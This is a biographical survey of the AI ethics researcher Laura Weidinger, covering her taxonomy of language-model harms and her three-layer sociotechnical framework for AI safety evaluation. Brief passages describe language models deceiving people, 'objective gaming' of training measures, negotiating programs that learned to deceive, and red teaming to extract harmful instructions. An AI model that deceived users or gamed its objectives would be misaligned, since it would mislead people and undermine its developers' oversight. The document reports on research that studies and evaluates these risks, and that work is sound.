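# Laura Weidinger: Career and Research on AI Harms and Safety Evaluation

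## Education, early work and positions at DeepMind

Laura Weidinger is an AI ethics researcher at Google DeepMind. She studies the harms that AI systems can cause and looks for ways to assess those risks in advance. Other researchers cite her mainly for a 2021 taxonomy of the ways language models can harm people or society, and a 2023 framework that extends the testing of AI systems to the people who use them and the society around them. Weidinger is the first of 23 authors on the taxonomy and the first of 13 on the framework.

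Language models, which run chatbots such as Google's Gemini, are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Alignment means making an AI system behave in line with human intentions or values, and safety evaluation means testing a system to estimate the risk that it causes harm. A sociotechnical approach treats a technology, its users and the society around it as one system. Weidinger describes nearly all her work as sociotechnical. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of AI systems*, the abstract of a talk at a 2024 machine-learning workshop, she argued that safety evaluation can miss hazards when it does not cover who uses a system and for what purpose. On her website, under the heading *Evaluating AI systems for Ethics & Safety*, she gives her goal as methods for "early risk assessment and mitigation".

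### Policy and cognitive science

Before moving into AI, Weidinger worked on technology policy at UK and EU levels as a policy executive at techUK, the trade association of the UK technology industry. The fullest account of her early career is The Gradient's *Laura Weidinger* (2022), the notes to an August 2022 podcast interview with Andrey Kurenkov. Her own 2024 biography describes the techUK job more loosely as "policy advisor".

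She then moved into cognitive science and researched human learning at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. She was also a guest lecturer at Ada, the National College for Digital Skills, in England. She has a master's degree from the School of Mind and Brain at Humboldt University of Berlin, where she focused on neuroscience, philosophy and cognitive science.

The Gradient listed policy before cognitive science but gave no dates, so it is unclear where the master's degree and the guest lecturing fit in the sequence. The degree and the research on learning may well have overlapped, since Humboldt and the Max Planck institute are both in Berlin, but this is a guess based on location.

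Weidinger's research in Berlin is connected to her later work. A short conference biography, Underline's *Laura Weidinger*, mentions earlier work on how humans make decisions and how they compare with machine learning systems in doing so. Research on learning and decisions usually involves experiments on human participants, a method Weidinger and her colleagues later used to study principles of justice and manipulation by AI.

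### Job titles at DeepMind

None of Weidinger's published biographies gives the date she joined DeepMind or the name of her team, but her publications provide a rough latest date for her joining. The earliest paper on her page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, is from October 2020. She wrote it with nine others, including the DeepMind researchers Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel. She was therefore working with the laboratory's staff by then, and may have started some time earlier, since papers take time to write.

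In August 2022 The Gradient introduced Weidinger as a senior research scientist with a focus on AI ethics. By the time of the 2024 workshop she was a staff research scientist, the next rank up, and led research on "novel approaches to ethics and safety evaluation". Her employer's name changed in between because Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, in April 2023.

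The latest dated evidence of Weidinger's affiliation is from March 2026, when *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) listed her at Google DeepMind and last among twelve authors. In machine learning, the last place usually goes to a senior researcher who supervised the work. The paper gives no job titles, so it does not show whether she was still a staff research scientist. It does show how close her research is to the company's products, because it describes the methods behind the manipulation results in the Gemini 3 model card, the document Google published about that model's properties and tests.

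On the home page of her website, Weidinger calls herself a "Responsible AI Researcher & Speaker", names no employer and gives a private email address. Another page gives a DeepMind address. Neither page is dated. The private address is not evidence that she has left DeepMind, since it is an ordinary choice for someone who invites speaking engagements.

She has also helped build models. In *Selected Research*, a list on the same website, Weidinger names four DeepMind systems she contributed to: Gopher, Sparrow, YouTutor and Gemini. Gopher was a large language model that DeepMind described in December 2021, and Sparrow was a chatbot from 2022. Judging by its name, YouTutor is a tutoring system. It is hard to estimate how much she contributed, because she is one of 80 authors on the Gopher paper and an author list that long does not show who did what.

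### The Cambridge doctorate

It is unclear whether Weidinger holds a doctorate. In August 2022, according to The Gradient, she was a PhD candidate at the University of Cambridge. Her research there, in philosophy of science, was on how to measure the ethics of AI systems. Two years later she listed degrees from Humboldt and Cambridge but did not give the level of either. She may have finished the doctorate by then, or the Cambridge degree could equally be an earlier one, since no biography accounts for her undergraduate studies.

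An undated biography on Underline, a platform that hosts conference talks, calls her "Dr. Weidinger", but the title may be a conference organiser's mistake. The biography accompanies a paper from a 2021 conference and gives her employer as DeepMind, not Google DeepMind, so it probably dates from before the merger of April 2023, and possibly from 2021. She was still a doctoral candidate at Cambridge in August 2022, so she can hardly have held that doctorate in 2021.

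On balance a completed doctorate is plausible but unconfirmed. A thesis record at Cambridge or a dated curriculum vitae would settle it.

### From learning agents to language models

Weidinger's first two papers with DeepMind researchers are about groups of agents, computer programs that act in a shared environment and affect one another's results, rather than about language. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020), by Raphael Köster, Kevin McKee and colleagues, is about conventions, rules that members of a group follow because the others do, like driving on the left. Agents find it harder to reach a convention when their preferences differ. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, and a "model-free" agent does this without an internal picture of the environment that it could use to plan ahead.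 *Modelling Cooperation in Network Games with Spatio-Temporal Complexity*, by Michiel Bakker, Richard Everett and colleagues, appeared in 2021 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. In a network game, each player's result depends on what its neighbours in the network do.

These papers link her Berlin research to her later work, because cooperation and convention both concern how individuals come to live with one another's choices. Her collaborations with McKee, Everett and the philosopher Iason Gabriel also began with these papers. Each of them worked on one or both, and all three joined Weidinger again for a 2023 experiment on the veil of ignorance, the idea that people choose fairer rules when they do not know their own position in society.

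Weidinger soon turned to language models. In March 2021 Zachary Kenton, Tom Everitt, Weidinger and three others released *Alignment of Language Agents*. That December she was an author of both the taxonomy of harms and the paper describing Gopher. According to dblp, 11 of the taxonomy's 23 authors also signed the Gopher paper. Many of the people who classified the harms of language models were therefore helping to build one at the time. This gave them close knowledge of the technology, and it also means the best-known classification of these harms came largely from employees of a company that develops such models.

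Lisa Anne Hendricks, a frequent co-author, presented the research of this period as a sequence. Hendricks's slides for a talk, *UCL ReadingGroup*, posted on Hendricks's website, list three joint papers from 2022 under the words "anticipate", "measure" and "mitigate". The taxonomy, in its shortened conference version, is for anticipating risks. *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, by Maribeth Rauh and colleagues, covers measuring them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items used to score and compare models. The Sparrow paper, by Amelia Glaese and colleagues, is about reducing harm by training a chatbot on human judgements. Weidinger is an author of all three but led only the taxonomy paper.

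Since then she has worked mostly on measurement. In *Selected Research*, Weidinger groups her main publications under four headings: taxonomising harm, evaluating risks of harm, red teaming (trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses) and alignment. The only paper under alignment is the veil of ignorance study.

Weidinger's output has also grown. Her CSAuthors bibliography, *Laura Weidinger*, lists 22 papers from 2020 to 2025, 13 of them from 2024 and 2025. The total is approximate because it counts the taxonomy and the framework twice each, once in full and once in a shortened, peer-reviewed version, and omits the veil of ignorance study. The 2025 titles include papers on chatbots that behave as if they were human, on AI assistants that fill in forms without giving away private information, and on how image models handle sensitive historical events.

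### Main collaborators

Of the five colleagues who recur in this work, Verena Rieser has the best-documented career. She came to DeepMind from university research on conversational AI. According to *Research Scientist at Google DeepMind*, a biography from the African machine-learning organisation Deep Learning Indaba, she took a doctorate at Saarland University in 2008, did postdoctoral research at Edinburgh and later founded a Google DeepMind team called VOICES ("Voices-of-all in alignment"). The team works on making models safer and more usable for diverse communities. Scottish AI's *Verena Rieser* also lists a professorship at Heriot-Watt University and the co-founding of ALANA, a conversational AI company.

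The table shows how many of Weidinger's papers each colleague co-authored, out of the 13 separate titles that dblp had recorded by July 2024. For William Isaac, Maribeth Rauh and John Mellor, the field listed is the subject of their joint papers with her, not a formal discipline.

| Collaborator | Field | Role in the joint work | Shared titles (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Isaac | Ethics and social effects of AI | Last author of the 2023 framework and of two 2024 papers, *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* and *STAR* (on red teaming) | 11 |
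| Iason Gabriel | Moral and political philosophy | Last author of the taxonomy and of the veil of ignorance study; first author of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) | 10 |
| Maribeth Rauh | Measurement of harmful text | First author of *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) and of the framework's shortened version (2024) | 8 |
| John Mellor | Evaluation and red teaming of language models | Second author of the 2021 taxonomy, *Characteristics of Harmful Text* and *STAR* | 6 |
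| Verena Rieser | Conversational AI and language generation | Senior staff research scientist; co-author of the framework, *STAR* and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* | 3 |

Isaac is the most consistent collaborator of the five, appearing on the first paper in 2020 and on the large evaluation papers of 2024. Rieser's count is low because the collaboration began only with the framework in 2023. Mellor is not listed on the framework but appears again on the red-teaming paper a year later, directly after Weidinger.

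## Classifying the harms of language models

Nine months before the taxonomy of harms appeared, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) published a narrower forerunner, *Alignment of Language Agents*. It examines what can happen when the designers of a language system intend one thing and build another, a problem the paper calls misspecification. For example, the training text may contain biases and errors that nobody wanted the system to learn, or the system may meet situations that its designers never considered. Kenton and colleagues expected misspecification to lead to four kinds of bad behaviour: deception, manipulation, harmful content and "objective gaming", in which a system scores well on its training measure without doing what the designers wanted.

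"Alignment of Language Agents" uses a definition of deception from research on animal signals that does not require intent. A system deceives a person if the person takes its message to mean something false and responds in a way that benefits the system, for instance by giving it a higher reward in training. A false statement that does not benefit the system counts only as an error.

Kenton and colleagues confined the paper to harms that follow directly from designers' mistakes, and listed the problems they left out. These included malicious use, undue trust in a system that sounds human, worse performance for speakers of some languages, job losses, and benefits that go mostly to wealthier countries. All of these became entries in the taxonomy. The two projects overlapped in time. Work on the taxonomy began in autumn 2020, and four of the paper's six authors also co-wrote the taxonomy.

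### The six risk areas

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues wrote *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) to help organisations that work on language models make responsible decisions, to inform public debate, and to guide researchers looking for remedies. They left the benefits of language models to other work and did not judge whether these outweigh the harms. They also excluded harms that arise during training (such as poor working conditions for people who label data), risks specific to particular applications, and risks from capabilities they thought were several years away.

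Weidinger and her co-authors collected risks from research in AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, and race and gender studies, and from news reports and the work of civil society organisations. They added others from their own experience and grouped the resulting 21 risks into six areas. Most entries include a short, usually invented exchange between a user and a model. They finished the work in summer 2021 and called the taxonomy "merely a starting point".

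The first area is discrimination, exclusion and toxicity. Training pushes a model to match the patterns in its training text, including the prejudices, so making the model better at imitating the text does not solve the problem. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-3 linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of cases.

Information hazards are harms from true statements. A model can memorise parts of its training text and repeat them. Lee Luda, a chatbot from ScatterLab, gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers this way. A model might also correctly infer a private fact about someone, such as their religion, from the way they write. Removing personal data from the training text would help prevent leaks, but it wouldn't prevent these inferences because they rely on data about other people.

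Misinformation arises because a model estimates which words are likely to come next, and a likely sentence may be false. A model trained on two true sentences, "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat", may give a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat", even if she doesn't own one. Training only on true statements would therefore not be enough to prevent misinformation. Misinformation can cause physical harm even when the subject looks harmless. For example, a driver in a foreign country who follows a chatbot's mistaken account of the traffic rules could cause a crash.

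In malicious uses, a person intends to do harm and uses a language model to do it more cheaply or effectively. Most email scams at the time opened with an automated message, and a human took over once the victim replied. A language model could continue the conversation for several more rounds and pick out the most gullible people before a human got involved.

Human-computer interaction harms come from people conversing with a language model. People respond socially to a chatbot that seems human even when they know it is a machine, and they may trust it too much or share too much with it. In one study, participants revealed more private information to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one.

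The last area is automation, access and environmental harms. These arise when many products rely on language models, benefiting some people and harming others. A customer service worker might keep their job but spend the day checking a model's answers, working at a faster pace and with less human contact. Weidinger and colleagues considered these risks harder to forecast than the others because they also depend on employers, markets and governments.

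### One case in several categories

One invented exchange shows how the areas overlap. A user reports a sudden headache, faintness, nausea and double vision, and asks whether this is dangerous. The chatbot replies that the user is probably just hungover. According to a footnote, these are symptoms of an aneurysm and need immediate emergency care.

Weidinger and her co-authors put this case under misinformation, as material harm from false or poor information. Hangovers are much more common than aneurysms and presumably come up more often in the training text, so a model is likely to answer "hangover" whatever is wrong with this particular user. The paper cites evidence that GPT-3 tends to give common answers where the correct one is rare, such as "America" in place of a town in Namibia. The same technical fault also appears in the discrimination area, where the paper uses this finding to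 illustrate exclusionary norms, because a preference for common answers can exclude unusual people.

A false reply does harm only if the user believes it, so the risk depends partly on human-computer interaction. Weidinger and colleagues argue that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people are more likely to rely on it. The language of the question matters too. In another of their examples, a model explains in English that dolphins are mammals but cannot answer the same question in Czech. A Czech speaker asking about a headache might similarly get no useful reply.

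Even a correct reply could fall within the taxonomy. For example, it classifies telling a patient about a severe diagnosis when no one is there to support them as an information hazard.

It is less clear whether the hangover reply is deceptive. The 2021 report suggests that "deception" may be the best word whenever a model causes a false belief, and cites *Alignment of Language Agents* in the same sentence. But that paper defines deception more strictly, and under its definition the reply would be an error unless training had rewarded the chatbot for reassuring people.

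The categories overlap because they sort harms by different criteria: the content of the output for misinformation, the user's intent for malicious use, and the type of product for human-computer interaction. One incident can fit all three. The overlap is a minor problem for a list meant to make people look for harms in several places, but anyone who used the six areas to count incidents would count some more than once.

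### The 2022 version

A shorter, peer-reviewed version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), appeared in June 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. It kept the six areas but renamed two. "Hate speech" replaced "toxicity" in the first, and the last became "environmental and socioeconomic harms". The paper dropped the invented exchanges and discussed the evidence and possible remedies for each observed risk. For medical and legal advice, one suggested remedy was for the model not to answer questions on sensitive subjects. In the headache case, this would prevent the false reassurance, but the user would still not know to call an ambulance.

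The 2022 paper also describes the method more fully. Researchers at DeepMind from several disciplines first held "horizon-scanning" workshops, where they listed known risks and tried to foresee new ones. They then reviewed the literature to understand the risks better and look for gaps.

The 2021 report labelled each risk as observed or anticipated, and the 2022 version moved the anticipated risks into separate, shorter subsections. A risk counts as observed if there is evidence of it from language models. Anticipated risks have no such evidence yet, but Weidinger and her co-authors thought them likely enough to deserve attention, often because of experience with other technologies. The table counts the risks that have their own heading in each version.

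| Risk area (2021 name) | Observed, 2021 | Anticipated, 2021 | Observed, 2022 | Anticipated, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Information hazards | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Misinformation harms | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Malicious uses | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Human-computer interaction harms | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
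| Total | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The 2022 headings add up to 20, but the paper still gives the total as 21. Weidinger and her co-authors merged some entries and split another, which probably explains the difference.

Two risks changed status. Disinformation moved from anticipated to observed, although the 2021 report already contained much of the evidence for it, including the case of a student who used GPT-3 to write a convincing fake blog post. Unequal access to the benefits of language models moved from observed to anticipated. The labels therefore depend partly on what Weidinger and her co-authors counted as evidence, and a change of label does not always mean that something new had happened.

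Weidinger and colleagues expected that more of the risks they anticipated would be observed over time. Of these, Weidinger has followed up manipulation most directly. The group listed it together with the loss of private information in 2021, then gave it a separate entry in 2022, supported mainly by an experiment in which two negotiating programs learned to deceive without being designed to. By 2026 she and her colleagues were testing manipulation in experiments with people. On malicious code, the group noted in 2021 that code written by language models still needed human correction to run smoothly, a limit that has since largely gone.

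### Gopher and the work that followed

The 2021 report appeared in the same month as *Scaling Language Models*, DeepMind's paper on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In that paper, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) cite the taxonomy as an overview of possible harms. They argue that many of these harms may be easier to address after the basic training, when developers know what the model is for. For instance, a chatbot should avoid toxic language, but a translation system may have to preserve it to be accurate. They add that this is an empirical claim, and that if later fixes fail, the mistakes remain until someone trains a new model.

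The paper's list of contributions includes Weidinger under two headings. She is listed with Sebastian Borgeaud and Lisa Anne Hendricks for "Model and data cards", the documents that describe a model, its training data and their intended uses, and with ten colleagues for the discussion. She is not listed for building the model or running the tests.

Neither version of the taxonomy has a list like this. Weidinger is first author of both, and the 2022 paper also names her as corresponding author, the contact for questions about the work. This is good evidence that she led the project, but it does not show which of the risks or ideas were hers.

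The Gopher tests also showed that the harms in the taxonomy were hard to measure. When Rae and colleagues tested for gender bias about occupations, changing "was" to "is" in the test sentences altered the results. Their toxicity and bias tests were also not tied to any application or group of users, so it was unclear what would count as a good result. Maribeth Rauh, who had worked on the bias tests, then led *Characteristics of Harmful Text*. DeepMind wrote a set of rules for the chatbot Sparrow, and people judged whether it had broken them.

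### The objection to general taxonomies

Rae and colleagues had found that a harm is hard to measure without an application in view. Berman, Cooper and colleagues (2024) later made a broader version of this point in *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation*. They argue that such taxonomies, citing the 2022 paper as one example, rarely include an explicit model of how AI, people and social structures produce harm together. Without one, they argue, readers absorb an unstated model in which the technology is the main cause of harm and its developers decide which harms to address. To show that this is a choice, they ask readers to imagine taxonomies for different social contexts instead of different technologies. A taxonomy for hospitals, for example, might start with staffing and waiting times and cover chatbots later.

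Berman and colleagues' most persuasive example is about language. The 2022 taxonomy treats worse performance in some languages as a harm and recommends covering those languages better in the training text. Yet some Australian Aboriginal and Māori communities care more about managing their own cultural knowledge, including language data, than about wider access to language technology. Collecting more of their data could reduce one harm and cause another. Berman and colleagues argue that some harms cannot be compared on a single scale, and that a decision like this one needs the community's leadership. They would put governance first, with affected communities or governments monitoring AI systems in use, but they do not explain how this would work.

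The best reply is that Weidinger and her co-authors did not offer the taxonomy for evaluating a particular application. They excluded application-specific risks from the start. They also wrote that deciding when a model is safe or fair enough requires input from a broad range of people, and that some local stereotypes may be found only through fieldwork. On this reading, the taxonomy lists kinds of harm to look for, which is useful before anyone knows which communities to consult. Berman and colleagues accept part of this, agreeing that taxonomies can help identify the people affected and usefully inform governance.

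*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) calls taxonomies like Weidinger's "invaluable for mapping the harm landscape" but too broad for assessing individual risks. For example, false information may be a high risk when a user asks about politics but a low risk when the user is writing fiction.

The reply works well for the taxonomy as a map, but it leaves two parts of the objection unanswered. The first is how a bad output leads to an injury. The taxonomy's mechanisms mostly explain why a model produces the output. In the headache case, they explain why the chatbot suggested a hangover, but whether the user survives may depend on living alone, on the distance to a hospital, or on a friend who insists on calling a doctor. The second is who chooses the harms. Only DeepMind researchers took part in the workshops behind the 2022 version. Weidinger and her coauthors wrote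 that the taxonomy would need more perspectives, but people outside the company had little say in the original list.

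## Testing AI systems in their human and social setting

Two years after the taxonomy, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to test whether a system's outputs hurt people. The framework covers all generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images, audio or video, and uses six risk areas similar to the taxonomy's.

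### Why testing the model is not enough

The argument starts from the fact that people suffer harm outside the test. A test of a model's outputs uses something that may lead to harm, such as a false statement, as a stand-in for the harm itself. Whether the false statement does any damage depends on a combination of technical, human and social factors, including who reads it, what they want from it, and whether anyone corrects it. For example, an invented fact matters less in a creative writing tool than in a news app. A test that leaves out the setting therefore cannot show that a system is safe, although it can give early warning that the system is unsafe.

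Weidinger and her co-authors borrow much of this from system safety, a branch of engineering. Older safety methods came from industries that handled hazardous materials under tightly controlled conditions. Engineers examined how each component could fail and added up the results to assess the whole system. This works badly where people and software interact freely, because their interaction can cause an accident even if no single part has failed.

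The argument is convincing, but it is stronger for some harms than for others. The harm from misinformation depends almost entirely on the setting. If a chatbot gives out someone's bank account number, the output itself does most of the harm, so testing the model alone is nearly enough. Weidinger and colleagues write in one place that context "ultimately determines" safety and in others that human and social factors "co-determine" the risk. The second wording is weaker, but it is easier to defend and supports the same conclusion.

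### The three layers

The framework divides safety evaluation into three layers, each of which takes in more of the context than the one before.

| Layer | Target of the test | Typical methods | Who should take the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model's outputs and technical parts, such as training data and filters | Benchmarks, ratings by human annotators, red teaming | Developers of the model |
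| Human interaction | People using the system, and its effects on them | Behavioural experiments, user research, monitoring of real use | Developers of the application |
| Systemic impact | Society, the economy and the natural environment | Pilot studies, impact assessments, forecasts | Governments and other outside groups |

The division of labour is based on what each group knows and controls. Model developers know their own system best. Application developers can see how customers use a product and can often adjust its filters. Governments have public data, a duty to protect the public and reasons to take a long view. Other outside groups may know a field such as finance or public health better than any AI company. These are only the groups' primary responsibilities, and Weidinger and her co-authors also want independent auditors to test capabilities.

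Researchers can work on all three layers at once, and some of the work at each can begin before a system is released, for example by studying the economic effects of a comparable technology. The layers also overlap. Red teaming is normally a capability test, but a researcher who records how much effort a person needs to get harmful instructions out of a model is measuring human interaction.

### Misinformation as a worked example

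Misinformation is the most detailed example in the 2023 paper. The concept is too broad to measure directly, so Weidinger and her co-authors break it into narrower concepts and then look for a measure of each.

Factual accuracy is the obvious thing to test at the capability layer, but it is a poor guide to whether something will mislead people. A generated video of a cat scuba diving is false, but hardly anyone will believe it, whereas a genuine photograph can mislead if someone uses it as evidence for a false claim. Accuracy tests include TruthfulQA, a benchmark that measures how often a model gives false answers it has picked up from human writing, and tests that check a model's statements against Wikipedia. Such tests also go out of date when knowledge is changing quickly, as it did during the Covid-19 pandemic.

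Testing whether people believe a claim requires human participants. Researchers can ask them to tell real content from generated content, or measure whether their opinions change after they read it. The answer depends on the audience. In one study the paper cites, people were better at spotting fake videos when the person shown matched their demographic group. Experiments can also show when a remedy backfires. For example, labelling some items as false can make people more inclined to believe unlabelled ones, though most of the evidence for this predates generative AI.

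The systemic layer covers how a claim spreads and how it affects public trust. Researchers can estimate how much false synthetic content is in circulation or track changes in trust in the news media. In May 2023, an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon circulated on Twitter, several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly fell. A capability test could have shown that an image generator produces realistic explosions, and an experiment could have shown that people found this picture believable. Neither would have predicted the market dip, which depended on how newsrooms check pictures and how quickly traders react.

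### Counting the existing tests

Weidinger and her co-authors collected every safety evaluation of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023, to see how much testing of each kind existed. An evaluation could be a set of inputs with a metric, or a method such as red teaming or a user study, but it had to report results from a generative system. They labelled each one by risk area, type of output and layer. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023), the blog post that announced the framework, reports that 85.6% of the evaluations were at the capability layer, 9.1% at human interaction and 5.3% at systemic impact. About three-quarters dealt with text, only four covered audio, and none covered video.

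In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (2024), Rauh, Marchal and colleagues repeated the exercise more systematically. They searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the websites of AI policy organisations, read the technical documents of the main models, followed citations and invited submissions through an online form. They found more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023, with much the same gaps as before.

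The split between layers in this larger collection is uncertain. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, cite it for the figures that less than 6% of evaluations accounted for human-AI interaction and less than 10% considered broader context. Rauh and colleagues write only that there are few of either kind. In October 2023, human interaction had the larger share, at 9.1% against 5.3% for broader context. Rounded up, these match the 2025 figures in reverse order, so someone may have swapped them by accident, but the shares could also have shifted as the collection grew. Either way, roughly 85% of the evaluations looked only at the model.

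These numbers describe the end of 2023 and are now three years old, but *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) still gives the number of known AI safety evaluations as more than 200, most of them on text.

The count probably understates how much testing with people took place. Companies try out products on users and seldom publish the results, and a benchmark is much quicker to produce than a long study, so a count of publications overrepresents benchmarks. Still, these biases would have to be very large to account for the whole gap. Rauh and her co-authors did not check the quality of the evaluations they counted.

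Even the well-covered areas were tested narrowly. Of the 95 evaluations of representation and toxicity harms, 23% measured bias through associations between gender and occupation. This was partly because researchers reused two datasets, Winogender and Winobias, that others had built to test whether a program can work out which person a pronoun refers to. The datasets became general tests of bias in language models, and researchers working on image generators later measured bias in the same way. Age, religion, disability and social class received much less attention.

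In *The Evals Gap* (2024), Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that had worked with governments and AI developers, expressed concern that policymakers and industry overestimate how many good evaluations exist and underestimate how long they take to develop.

### Practice inside Google DeepMind

*Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind tested Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models. The company ran two kinds of evaluation. Development evaluations gave the team building the model regular feedback on successive versions. Assurance evaluations took place before the release decision and used prompts the team had not seen.

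The separation is meant to prevent two known problems. First, test questions can end up in a model's training data, so the model has in effect seen the answers. Second, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it (Goodhart's law). A team that sees the same safety test every week will tend to improve the model's score on that test, whether or not the model becomes safer.

A panel of senior staff, the Responsibility and Safety Council, reviews the company's work on ethical and safety grounds, and a separate council deals with extreme risks. Before the first Gemini release, the Responsibility and Safety Council met to learn how to interpret the assurance results it was about to receive. Its reviews could also lead to new tests. For example, researchers developed better measures of bias after reviews of early models that handled images showed a need for them. In one type of test,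 researchers ask a model questions about a photograph that cannot be answered from the image, such as the education level of the person shown. A model that answers anyway may be relying on a stereotype.

Human red teamers changed their approach during a conversation in response to Gemini's replies, which is not possible with a fixed list of prompts. Because this work can expose people to disturbing material, another internal committee checked the plans for training, limits on hours, the right to opt out and a living wage. Outside organisations also tested the model, though giving them access took computing power and engineers' time.

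This testing is more careful than running a few benchmarks, but most of it still belongs to the capability layer. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that the tests of Gemini's behaviour relied primarily on static benchmarks, such as BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. They cite human-AI interaction experiments at several leading laboratories as proof that such work is feasible, and leave much of the application testing to later product teams. Under the 2023 framework, evaluations were also supposed to have real consequences. The 2024 paper includes no example of a result that delayed or stopped a release, so it is hard to tell how much influence the tests had on releases.

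### Learning from medicine, aviation and cars

The 2025 paper on evaluation science has a broader group of authors. Weidinger and Deborah Raji, who researches AI accountability at the University of California, Berkeley, contributed equally to it. The other eight include people from Microsoft, Hugging Face, Stanford and Anthropic.

It mainly criticises static benchmarks. These helped researchers pursue shared goals, but companies and governments now also use them to decide on releases, advertise products, buy software and make policy. Weidinger and colleagues argue that benchmarks are unsuited to these uses. A score in one setting may not predict behaviour in another, and many benchmarks lose their usefulness within months. Some are meant to measure vague concepts such as "general intelligence". Others lack validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. The 2023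 paper gives the example of a test of harmful stereotypes that included the innocuous word pair "Norwegian" and "salmon".

They propose instead to learn from fields that already have to show that their products are safe. One lesson is that measurements must track real-world risks, before and after release. Aircraft designers use simulations before anyone flies, and drug companies test in stages before a medicine reaches vulnerable patients. Some side effects appear only later. Reports to a US vaccine database helped reveal cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. Health authorities then issued a warning and adjusted the recommended dosage for the group most affected, males aged 12 to 17.

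Measurements also need revision as understanding improves. Car safety efforts first focused on drivers' mistakes. As deaths kept rising, attention moved to how well the car itself protected people in a crash, which in Europe later included pedestrians and cyclists. Similarly, if it turned out that users often misunderstand code written by an AI model, even though the code works, developers could add a test of how readable the code is.

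The last lesson is that good testing needs institutions with money and authority. After the United States passed a vehicle safety law in 1966, a federal agency monitored cars and enforced standards. By the early 1980s, this work had led to recalls of millions of vehicles and tyres. The agency later estimated that safety measures saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012.

The comparison has limits, some of which the paper discusses. A drug has an approved use and a dose, but the same chatbot may help with homework or a divorce, and may answer the same question differently each time. The paper suggests starting with high-risk uses such as medicine, law, education and finance. It gives little attention to the difficulty of counting harms. Road deaths are easy to count, but nobody has a comparable number for people misled by chatbots, which makes it harder to know whether a new test has made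 anyone safer.

### Cost, cause and conflict of interest

Testing of this kind is expensive. The 2025 paper gives the example of HELM, a large collection of benchmarks from Stanford. Running it once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models, even though two companies waived their charges, and took 20,000 hours on specialised chips for the open ones. Older language benchmarks ran on a laptop in a few hours. The example shows that evaluation needs more money. Since HELM is itself a set of benchmarks, its cost also weakens the case for preferring benchmarks because they are cheap.

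In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues answered the cost objection by recommending quick automated tests during development and slower studies for important decisions. They also suggested adapting existing methods from psychology and economics, and noted that hazards become more expensive to fix the later they are found. This is reasonable, but they did not estimate the cost of an evaluation at all three layers, so a small developer could not tell from the framework whether it could afford one.

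Tracing effects on society to one AI system is harder still. If trust in the news falls, the cause could be a particular chatbot, all chatbots, social media or a political scandal. The 2023 paper acknowledges that evaluation may miss small and poorly understood effects, and gives the example of the link between social media and teenage eating disorders, which was difficult to trace even in hindsight. Researchers can narrow down the cause by comparing similar groups with different access to a system. One team compared activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, in places with more and less access to ChatGPT. Organisations can also introduce a system in stages and compare groups that have it with groups that do not.

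Such comparisons usually need a system that people are already using, so the results come late. Weidinger and her co-authors recognise this as the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are unclear, but hard to change by the time they are known. They propose testing repeatedly, monitoring after release and giving people who experience harm a way to seek a remedy. That may be the best available policy, but it means the systemic layer is better suited to guiding governments on generative AI in general than to helping a company decide whether to release its next model.

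The conflict of interest is the most serious of these problems. The framework makes model developers mainly responsible for capability tests and application developers mainly responsible for tests with people. Weidinger and her co-authors note that the two are often the same company, and all 13 of them worked for such a company when they wrote the paper.

Weidinger and her co-authors recognized this danger. In their 2023 paper, they call for evaluation teams that are separate from development teams, independent evaluators who keep their tests secret from developers, and legitimate public processes to decide what counts as safe enough. Google DeepMind's assurance evaluations put part of this into practice. Hiding the prompts keeps the development team from building a model to suit the test, but the company still has an interest in releasing the model, and the members of its safety council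 are its own employees. Outside testers help more if they can choose what to test and publish what they find. For Gemini, the company invited the outside testers and arranged their access.

### Later uses of the layers

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) builds on the systemic layer by measuring how well a country could withstand harm from AI. It covers how exposed the country is, how well it could respond to a sudden shock and what it is doing to prepare for the longer term. For cyberattacks, the indicators might include dependence on digital services and the number of security professionals. For chemical and biological attacks, they might include stocks of medicines and checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

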